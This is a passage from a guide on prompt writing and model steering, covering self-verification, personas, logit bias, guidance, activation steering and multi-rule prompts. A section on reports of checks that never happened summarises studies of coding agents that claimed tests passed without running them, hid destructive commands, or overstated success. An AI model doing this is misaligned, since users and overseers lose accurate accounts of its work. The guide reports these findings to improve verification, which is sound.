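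If the draft is still in the context during step 3, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared several versions. In the *joint* version, the model writes the questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft visible. In the *two-step* version, it answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft, and in the *factored* version, each question gets its own prompt. *Factor+revise* adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares its answer with the draft.

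| Version | Birthplace lists, names right | Wikipedia category lists, items right | Biographies, statements right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. (The two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the gap between the two-step and factored versions means little.)

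The check also removed some correct content. In the two-step version, the average number of wrong names per birthplace list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. Biographies lost a smaller share of their correct content. Multiplying the average number of statements by the share that were right gives roughly 9.3 right and 7.3 wrong statements per draft, compared with 8.8 and 3.5 after factor+revise.

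Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions. On the category lists, 22% of items were right with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's claim in the prompt, and in a few examples ChatGPT tended to answer yes to such questions whether or not the claim was true.

Because the model answers from memory, it can also make the same error in both steps and so confirm it, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. This is less of a problem in the memo review, because the prompt can include the memo with every question.

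### Rewriting the check in the memo prompt

A guide for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contains a more specific check for legal, financial and other high-risk answers. Singh and Okcular (2025), in *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, tell the model to reread its answer for unstated assumptions, overly strong language, and numbers that the context doesn't support. The model should then soften or qualify whatever it finds. That suits strong language, but "roughly 12%" is no less invented than "12%", so the memo prompt should ask for deletion instead:

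> Before you finish, go through the figures in your draft one at a time. For each one, find the sentence in the memo that gives it, or the figures in the memo you calculated it from. Delete any figure that has neither. Then make sure every criticism names the passage it concerns. Leave anything that passes as it is.

The last sentence is meant to limit the damage a check can do to a good draft. The wording is an illustration, and a writer should test it against the original before relying on it. It calls for sentences from the memo rather than the model's reasoning because Anthropic warns that several current Claude models may decline prompts to write out their reasoning.

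If a model writes and checks a draft in response to a single prompt, it can still see the draft while checking it. A program can avoid this by making three more calls to the model. In the first, the model turns the draft into questions, such as "How much does the project cost, according to the memo?" In the second, it answers them from the memo alone, and in the third, it compares the answers with the draft and revises it.

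Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of a general check with a specific one in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They gave GPT-6 Astra 419 reports in which coding agents described their own work, along with records of what the agents had done. For the general check, they asked the model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" For the specific check, called FaithDetector, they had the model pick out each claim and compare it with the records, using a list of common faults such as overstated success. FaithDetector scored 93% and the general check about 80% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms.

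This supports specific checks, but the two versions differed in procedure as well as wording. The model was also judging other agents' reports, which may be easier than judging its own.

### Checklists and rubrics for writing

No program can score whether a review is fair, so researchers usually have a model apply written criteria. *RefineBench* (2025) used checklists to score answers to 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Most models gained little in five rounds of finding and fixing their own faults, but improved significantly when the researchers supplied feedback. Reasoning models also struggled without feedback, because they kept fixing aspects they had already addressed. A model that overlooks a memo's budget in the first round may therefore overlook it in all five unless the prompt mentions budgets.

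In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model trained for the purpose wrote a rubric for each writing request. An assessment then listed the requirements the draft didn't meet, and the writing model revised the draft, sometimes more than once. Across six writing models, these revisions generally scored higher than unrevised drafts or revisions based on general feedback. But a text revised to meet a rubric can score well on it without being better to read, so a fair test needs raters who haven't seen the rubric.

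*iRULER* (2026) describes a tool that helps people revise their writing by giving reasons for each rubric score and suggesting changes that would raise it. In controlled experiments, it improved the writing more than a read-only rubric did, according to a model acting as judge. A prompt could likewise ask for a reason and a proposed change under each criterion. But all three results concern criteria or feedback from outside the writing model, so they don't show how well a model applies a rubric to its own draft.

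### The word "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" just before they correct themselves. In three studies from 2025, researchers added the word to a model's output to see whether a correction would follow.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Whenever the model tried to end its reasoning, the software blocked the end marker and wrote "Wait" instead. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems.

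They also compared different words, each added twice. "Wait" solved one more AIME problem than "Hmm" and tied with it on two other tests. Making the model continue without any added word lowered its score on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond from 57.6% to 55.1%, a difference of five questions. These results are not enough to show that "Wait" works better than other words.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models miss their errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Each test item contained an error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The error appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, in the same words. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of items on which the model still reached the right answer, the *blind spot* is

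$$B = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off, adding "Wait" raised the share of right answers from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% when reasoning was on.

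Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to training data. The median example in five ordinary instruction datasets contains no correction words, while the medians in two large collections of reasoning text are 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Every item in this benchmark started with a wrong answer, so the test measures how often "Wait" leads a model to correct a wrong answer, but not how often it leads a model to abandon a right one. Most of the errors also came from outside the model. When Tsui collected real model mistakes and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them.

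Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, added "Wait" to models' answers on AIME 2024, whether right or wrong.

| Model | First accuracy | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
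| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The last model, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, almost never changed its answer. Other models sometimes changed their answer and then changed it back. In Wu's example, a model first answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the error after a second "Wait".

Wu's small gains and Tsui's large ones are compatible, because "Wait" can prompt a model to use what it knows but adds no knowledge. The models could fix most of the errors in Tsui's study, whereas many AIME problems were too hard for the models Wu tested.

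Most prompt writers can't use the trick directly because it requires control over the model's output. With its 4.6 models, Anthropic stopped letting developers write the beginning of Claude's reply. Prompt writers can still use Tsui's other finding by pasting the draft into a new conversation as a text to assess, which moves any error from the model's own reply to the user's message. This suits checking whether a review is fair, because the checker has to read the review, but hiding the draft from the checker seems safer when checking figures.

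### Wrong answers and unfinished work

Anthropic recommends ending a prompt with a request to verify the answer against named criteria, and reports that this reliably catches errors, especially in code and maths. The exception is Claude Opus 5, which checks its work unprompted. For that model, Anthropic advises developers to delete requests such as "double-check your answer" because they cause *over-verification*, in which the model repeats checks it has already made. Anthropic says that deleting them saves tokens "with no loss in quality".

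The claim is plausible, and Tsui's and Wu's results also suggest that a general prompt to look again adds little for a model that already corrects itself while reasoning. But "no loss" is hard to establish when errors are rare. If a check lowered the share of wrong answers from 5% to 4%, detecting the difference at the usual significance level and power would take about 6,700 independent outputs with the check and as many without it. Anthropic publishes neither the size of its test nor the error rates.

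In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of. The model also invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, though it was more accurate overall. Another round of checking may not fix false confidence, since the model was already unsure. Asking the model to say which claims are uncertain addresses the problem more directly.

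OpenAI's advice seems to be the opposite of Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. It suggests asking the model to verify that it has completed the requested work, and its sample prompt tells the model to carry out any remaining steps before ending its turn.

The two companies are mostly addressing different failures. "Double-check your answer" asks the model to review finished work, while OpenAI's check is meant to catch missing work. Anthropic recommends a check like OpenAI's for another of its models, Claude Fable 5, which occasionally ends a turn by announcing what it will do next. Anthropic suggests telling the model to check its last paragraph and, if that paragraph contains a plan or a promise, to do the work immediately.

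However, the two companies' advice partly conflicts. In its sample prompt, OpenAI also tells the model to follow through if any part of the result "still needs verification", an instruction Anthropic would have developers remove for Opus 5. A team that used one prompt for both models might pay for redundant checks on one of them. OpenAI publishes no data on its advice either, so the team would have to run its own ablation and count wrong answers, unfinished tasks and tokens separately.

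Anthropic says to remove verification instructions for Opus 5 rather than rewrite them, which would also rule out the specific check for the memo prompt. But that check contains a rule about content as well as a request to look again. On Opus 5, the writer could keep the rule as an ordinary instruction ("Use only figures that the memo gives or that you can calculate from them") and drop the request.

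### Reports of checks that never happened

A model asked to check its work can write "I have checked every figure against the memo" whether or not it did. Coding agents leave a log of their commands, so researchers can compare what the agents report with what they did.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports on 14 agent configurations, each run 18 times. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI had five such runs, Claude Code had two, and most configurations had none. Because the count combines all three faults, it gives only an upper limit on false claims about tests.

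Claims that go beyond what the agent checked seem to be a much bigger problem. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them (margin of error about 4.5 points). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents took back after a user objected, 69% overstated success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, so the user got the same errors.

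*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, shows a subtler version. Nine final reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

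Even when an agent really runs a test, a pass may be weak evidence that it has dealt with every problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents ran some kind of test on 99.7% of requests, but a passing last run wasn't associated with fewer "silent misses", problems that an agent passed over without mentioning (odds ratio 1.33, interval 0.91 to 1.98, which includes no effect).

A self-check that asks for evidence may help. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to compare each claim in a progress report with a tool result from the same session, and to say when something is unverified. In Anthropic's tests, this "nearly eliminated" invented status reports, even on tasks meant to provoke them, but it gives no rates. The instruction also covers skipped steps and failed tests, so the effect of asking for evidence alone is unknown.

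Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* suggests a shorter rule for the agent's instruction file: "Run the tests before reporting a task complete, and show the output." The output in the final message is still text the model wrote, so a program should compare it with the log. The rule should also require a test run after the last edit, which would have exposed the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's file. For bug fixes, Anthropic advises having the agent write a test that fails because of the bug before changing anything else. If the same test passes later and the agent couldn't edit it, that is good evidence that the bug is gone.

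Agents already respond to some outside signals without being told to. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) lists tests, runtime errors and tools that scan code for mistakes. A developer has to spell out any other check, such as whether a page looks right.

The memo review has no command log, but the prompt can require an appendix that puts each figure next to the exact memo sentence it came from. A program can then search the memo for each sentence, which will catch invented quotations. Somebody still has to read the pairs, because a real sentence may not support the figure next to it.

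## Words that steer content, compared with direct changes to the model

The word "frank" in the memo prompt states no rule. It works because a language model continues a text much as similar texts continue, and reviews that somebody asked to be frank contain more criticism than other reviews. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. If $s$ is the steering term, $c$ the rest of the context and $w$ a possible next word, then

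$$p(w \mid c, s) = p(w \mid c)\,\frac{p(s \mid c, w)}{p(s \mid c)}$$

The fraction is how often the steering term occurs in contexts that continue with $w$, divided by how often it occurs in all such contexts. Suppose that 2% of requests for a review contain "frank", but 6% of requests whose review continues with "fails" contain it. Adding "frank" then triples the probability of "fails". This holds for a model that has learned its training text perfectly. Instruction tuning and preference alignment change the size of the shift, so only a test can show how strongly a particular model reacts to a word.

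Several parts of a prompt can steer the model's output. A topic word makes related vocabulary more likely, sometimes by accident, as when "strain" in a tool's description changed the ratings in Szeider's experiment. A role such as "auditor" brings in features common to texts by auditors. An example of a finished review shows the model a length, layout and tone to follow.

The style of the surrounding text also affects the output, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer. It also advises developers switching to this model to reconsider instructions like "be concise", because the model is already more concise than earlier ones. An adjective that is useful with one model can therefore be excessive with a newer one.

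### How well naming a trait works

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested steering at three levels of detail. The broadest level was a general trait, such as enthusiasm. The middle level was a way of expressing that trait, such as celebratory emphasis, and the finest was an exact string, such as "hooray". The 72 targets covered personality, sentiment and features of language.

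Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions with and without a prompt that described the target. GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 on meeting the target, on following the question and on fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, which stays low if any one of them is low. Averaged over models and subjects, the prompt raised the combined score from 1.0 to 2.9 for general traits, from 1.0 to 3.1 for ways of expressing them and from 0.1 to 3.0 for exact strings.

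These results suggest that a model would follow "Discuss the memo's weaknesses before its strengths", which describes one way of being frank, about as well as a general instruction to be frank. A reader can also check more easily whether the model followed the specific instruction.

Adding three examples to the prompt raised the average score from 2.90 to 3.35 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.90 to 3.24 on Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 3.10 to 3.12 on Gemma-2-9B. Xu and colleagues also tried up to 16 examples on a few targets. For the two broader levels, the first few examples often produced most of the gain. For exact strings, further examples usually helped less and sometimes lowered the score, possibly because the model also picked up incidental features of the examples.

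### What a persona changes

Many prompts start with a role, such as "You are an expert economist". A role can change how an answer sounds without changing whether it is right, so a test has to measure the two separately.

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question with a neutral system prompt, with a short expert role and with a detailed role chosen from 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers on a five-point scale without being shown which prompt had produced them.

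| System prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| Short expert role | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, chosen by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Detailed role, chosen by similarity and a second model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The average hardly changed because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancelled out. The detailed roles had larger effects, but Xiao and colleagues wrote them to encourage professional terminology, so they included style instructions as well as a role. The short role is therefore better evidence about the effect of roles themselves. It raised depth by 0.19 points, lowered clarity by 0.18 and did not change accuracy.

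Detailed roles slightly improved answers when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain, but made answers somewhat worse when they wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. With the better method of choosing a role, the average score rose from 4.38 to 4.40 for advice and fell from 4.44 to 4.32 for explanations. A role may add caution and structure that a worried patient needs, along with jargon that is unnecessary in an explanation of inflation.

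Haiku scored accuracy by judgement, and it might have missed an error phrased in expert vocabulary. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) also used questions with known answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest.

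Longer personas hurt performance more, so part of the loss may come from extra text of any kind. Hu and colleagues didn't report MMLU results for a neutral text of the same length. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, they compared each expert persona with a random one. With Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the expert persona generally did better on its own subject. But with two models trained on the output of a reasoning model, every persona improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science. For those models, the additional context probably mattered more than the role.

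With personas, MT-Bench scores out of 10 rose by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but fell by 0.65 for coding. These differences are uncertain because each category has only ten questions. In one science example, the persona supplied no new facts but led to a more structured answer, which the judge model rated higher.

A persona can also strengthen a behaviour that a model already has, such as refusing harmful requests, but it can't restore one that training has removed. A detailed "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals of harmful requests on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%. The two models trained on reasoning output refused no harmful requests with any persona, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to later training that erased the models' safety training.

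The effect of a role on accuracy varies even between closely related models, as the Wharton tests of Gemini showed. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study of 162 roles that found no reliable benefit. Emotional framing left accuracy almost unchanged in the largest test. A writer who wants the memo review to sound like an auditor's has reason to try "You are an auditor", but little reason to expect it to make the figures more accurate.

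### Adding a number to a token's score

Software can also change the output without any words in the prompt. The simplest method is *logit bias*, which adds a fixed number $b$ to one token's logit each time the model chooses a token. At temperature 1, a token with probability $p$ then has the probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b}}$$

If $p$ is 40% and $b$ is −2, the numerator is $0.4 \times 0.135 = 0.054$, and the new probability is $0.054/0.654$, or about 8%.

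| Probability without a bias | Bias of −2 | Bias of −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72% | 11% |
| 40% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.007% |

A negative logit bias always lowers a token's probability at the step where it is applied, whereas a written ban made some unlikely words more likely in Rana's experiment. OpenAI's logit bias setting accepts values from −100 to 100, and −100 amounts to a complete ban.

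Logit bias is limited because it applies to a token in every context. A developer could block "it is important to note" by putting a large negative bias on the token for "note", but the model could then no longer write "the auditors note a shortfall". The developer would also need a separate bias for each form of the word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Longer words that contain a biased token also become harder to produce. Logit bias therefore suits a rare word that has no legitimate use in the output. It can't make a review less flattering, because flattery doesn't depend on any single token.

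### Guidance with a negative prompt

*Guidance* uses the context by running the model with two prompts and exaggerating the difference between them. The positive prompt describes the wanted output and the negative prompt describes what to move away from. For each possible next token, the software computes

$$\log p_{\text{neg}} + \gamma\,[\log p_{\text{pos}} - \log p_{\text{neg}}]$$

and rescales the results into probabilities that add up to one. With $\gamma = 0$ this reproduces the negative prompt and with $\gamma = 1$ the positive one. Values above 1 push the output beyond what the positive prompt would produce.

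Suppose that the review has reached "The argument is" and that only three words can follow. The negative prompt asks for a flattering review and the positive prompt for a frank one:

| Next word | Flattering prompt | Frank prompt | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 50% | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| solid | 30% | 40% | 38% | 30% |
| weak | 20% | 40% | 57% | 68% |

At $\gamma = 2$, guidance calculates each word's weight by squaring its probability under the frank prompt, then dividing by its probability under the flattering (negative) prompt. "Solid" and "weak" are equally likely under the frank prompt, but guidance favours "weak" because it is less likely under the flattering one. Unlike "Do not flatter", the negative prompt contains no negation for the model to miss.

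The division can also make a nonsensical word much more likely than either prompt does. A word with a probability of 0.1% under the frank prompt and 0.001% under the flattering one would get a weight of $0.001^2/0.00001 = 0.1$, which would give it a probability of almost 7% in this example. Strong guidance can therefore make a text incoherent.

In *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) brought the method from image generation to language models. They tested it on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models and reported that on several tasks it improved results about as much as doubling the model's size. Running two prompts roughly doubles the computation for each token, so compared with a model twice the size, guidance saves memory more than computation. People preferred the guided answers of GPT4All, an early open assistant, in 75% of comparisons. The large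 comparisons of steering methods from 2025 and 2026 don't include guidance, so there is little evidence on how it compares with a good prompt on a current model.

### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes the model's internal numbers instead of its final scores. In a common version, a researcher collects answers that show a trait and answers that don't, runs the model on both sets and averages the activations at one layer for each set. The difference between the two averages is the *steering vector* $z$. While the model writes a new answer, the software replaces each token's activations $A$ with

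$$A' = A + \alpha z$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If flattering answers averaged (3, 1) and neutral ones (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0), and steering away from flattery with $\alpha = -0.5$ would subtract 1 from the first number at every token. Real activations have thousands of numbers.

A steering prompt also changes a model's activations, so researchers can compare it directly with activation steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran models on the same answer with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference varied widely from token to token. With a sycophancy prompt, for example, it was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less flattering, while activations at many other tokens hardly changed. The usual form of activation steering applies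 a change of equal strength at every token.

Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a replacement for the prompt. It estimates from each token's activations how strongly to steer the model at that token. They tested it on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed each trait, on a scale up to 100, at the steering strength where they were as coherent as the prompted answers.

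| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained equal push, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained push that varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained equal push, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained push that varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

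Varying the steering strength from token to token helped considerably when the software changed only one layer, but equal strength on every token worked about as well when it changed every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model can redistribute equal steering over the right tokens in its later layers. A method can therefore get good results without copying how a prompt affects each token.

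The methods in the last four steering rows were trained on answers produced with a steering prompt, so they aren't independent of prompting. The training data excluded answers in which the prompt had failed, which may be how these methods could outperform the prompt.

Prompting was harder to beat on format instructions, such as a required number of sections. Some of these include a number, which a single steering vector can't represent. Prompts alone achieved 62–86% compliance across four models. With access to the activations, a varying push to them at one layer can be added to the prompt. This combination achieved 83–93% compliance, though coherence fell by up to six points.

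### Prompting against activation steering

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which steers Google's Gemma-2 models towards 500 concepts. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Prompting scored 0.73 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.08 on the 9-billion-parameter model. The difference of averages scored 0.18 and 0.32. Vectors from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split activations into many separate features, scored 0.15 and 0.19. Heyman and Vandeputte's best method later scored 0.87 and 1.12, ahead of prompting on both models, but its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant to the questions.

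The results from Xu and colleagues help explain why prompting usually works better. The combined scores below range from 0 to 4 and are averaged over their three models and three subjects. The RePS method trains the steering vector on pairs of wanted and unwanted answers.

| Method | General trait | Way of expressing it | Exact string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
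| Prompt with three examples | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Difference of averages | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| RePS | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

For general traits, activation steering matched a plain prompt and sometimes beat it. But the activation methods used 70 pairs of example answers for each target, while the plain prompt used none. When the prompt included just three of those pairs, the activation methods did worse on average, even for general traits.

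The difference of averages had almost no effect when the goal was an exact string. Any sentence can sound more enthusiastic, so a constant push can work throughout an answer. But a string such as "Hooray" has to appear at one suitable point, and a stronger constant push carries no information about where that point is. Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers less fluent and less relevant, often without producing the required string.

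These comparisons used small open models because researchers need access to the activations. Larger models may follow steering prompts better, but their activations might also be easier to steer, so the size of the gap on current frontier models is unknown.

### Damage to other abilities

A model can express a concept fluently even though it has become worse at maths or easier to manipulate. *AxBench* wouldn't detect this, because it checks only the concept, fluency and relevance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. It compared 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting, on the same two Gemma-2 models.

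Any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the better prompt also did more damage. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, the strongest of those that Yang and colleagues highlight, raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered scores for the other abilities by an average of 12% of each measure's range. Stronger activation changes generally did more damage, though some very weak ones improved unrelated scores.

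Prompting isn't better for every purpose. Activation steering could express a concept more strongly than either prompt did, and its strength is adjustable, so a researcher who needs a strong effect may accept the damage. The overall damage score also gives eleven measures equal weight, but a developer who cares mainly about maths or safety would weight them differently.

Yang and colleagues also report changes in the smaller model's answers for 50 concepts. The first three columns of figures give results for English questions, on scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

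| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

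The first two rows are the most useful to prompt writers. Both methods put words in front of the question, but one used a prompt that a language model wrote for each concept, while the other inserted the concept into a standard sentence. The tailored prompts had a larger effect and reduced relevance only about a third as much. A comparison that uses a careless prompt can therefore make activation steering look better than it is.

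### Steering only the first tokens

A prompt affects the model from the start of the context, whereas activation steering usually continues until the answer ends. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested whether steering could stop much earlier. They changed the activations of only the last prompt token, or of that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering.

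There is a mathematical reason to expect this to resemble a prompt. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and takes a weighted average of their *values*, the information it reads from them. Suppose that the last token of a question has weight 3 and value $v_t$, and that an added prompt word would have weight 1 and value $v_p$. Changing the existing token so that it has weight 4 and value

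$$\frac{3v_t + v_p}{4}$$

makes the same contribution to the average as the two separate tokens. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable change exists under certain conditions, for one attention head and with the rest of the context fixed. Their measurements on OLMo 3 7B show that the match tends to get worse as the prompt gets longer, so the proof doesn't mean that one altered token can replace a whole system prompt.

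Zhu and Zhu tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on five tasks and found that steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to accuracy on knowledge or maths questions. In one example, they steered only the last token of a request for instructions to make a dangerous opioid. The model began its answer with "Sorry" and continued the refusal without further steering, much as an added "Wait" can start a correction.

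The effect can also last beyond the opening words. Steering at the start influenced how models formatted their final answer after a stretch of reasoning. The altered token stays in the context, where the model can attend to it when generating later tokens, and the first words of an answer also influence the rest. Zhu and Zhu's experiments can't show which of these two influences matters more.

How direct steering compared with prompting depended on the task. Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and putting a maths answer in a box. Steering had a stronger effect on refusing harmful requests and on giving the maths answer in plain text. The models may box answers by default, which the plain-text instruction would have to override. If so, steering is most useful where prompts are weakest, but two formatting tasks are too few to establish this.

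### What users of closed models can reach

Anyone who can write a prompt can use steering terms, roles and examples. The direct methods need more access:

| Method | What the user needs | Available on closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | A setting that changes token scores | On some models |
| Guidance with a negative prompt | Scores for all likely next tokens under two prompts, and control over each choice | Not through ordinary settings |
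| Activation steering | Access to the model's activations | Only if the provider offers it |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's newest models support logit bias. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, still lists the setting, but warns that support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In 2025, Microsoft listed logit bias among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure didn't support. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 tells developers to omit temperature and the settings that return log-probabilities, but doesn't mention logit bias. It is safer to send a test request before relying on logit bias with a reasoning model.

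Because GPT-6.2 doesn't provide log-probabilities, a developer has to test the effect of "frank" by running an ablation on many reviews. A researcher using an open model can measure directly how much the word changes the probability of "fails" at a given point.

Some settings can do part of what steering terms do. OpenAI's reference page lists a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high, which could replace "be concise". It also lists a setting that makes the output match a given JSON structure. In WISE, written instructions alone often failed to do this. Neither setting can make a review more critical, so on a closed model the writer of the memo prompt has to do that with words. The writer can test "frank" against a more specific instruction, such as discussing weaknesses first, on the same memos.

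## What happens when a prompt contains many rules

A prompt can fail often even if the model follows each of its rules almost all the time. Suppose that a system prompt has twenty rules and that the model keeps each one in 98% of its outputs. If the failures are independent, the share of outputs that keep all twenty is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so a third of the outputs break at least one rule.

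Failures may not be independent, so the share of outputs that follow all twenty rules could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It would be 60% if no output broke more than one rule, because the twenty failure rates of 2% would add up to 40%. It would be 98% if the same 2% of outputs broke every rule.

The 98% is also doubtful if the writer measured it by testing each rule alone. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to ten compatible rules for one writing task. They predicted how often a model would keep all ten by multiplying the rates for the individual rules, which assumes that keeping one rule doesn't affect the chance of keeping another. The prediction missed by 34 percentage points on average when each rule was tested alone, but by only 2 when the other nine rules were also in the prompt. Most of the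 error therefore came from testing the rules alone rather than from assuming independence.

That effect can be drastic. In a set of coding tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed a limit on line length 99% of the time when it was the only style rule and 20% of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other rules required a licence notice at the top of the code, and the models may have broken the limit by copying the notice in long lines. If so, the two rules were compatible, but obeying one made it easy to break the other.

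### Which rules suffer most

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 newer models on prompts with 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 kinds. Programs checked whether the models followed each rule. For some of the rules, the table compares how often the models followed them when each was the only rule in the prompt with the average across all prompts.

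| Rule | Alone | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Include a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

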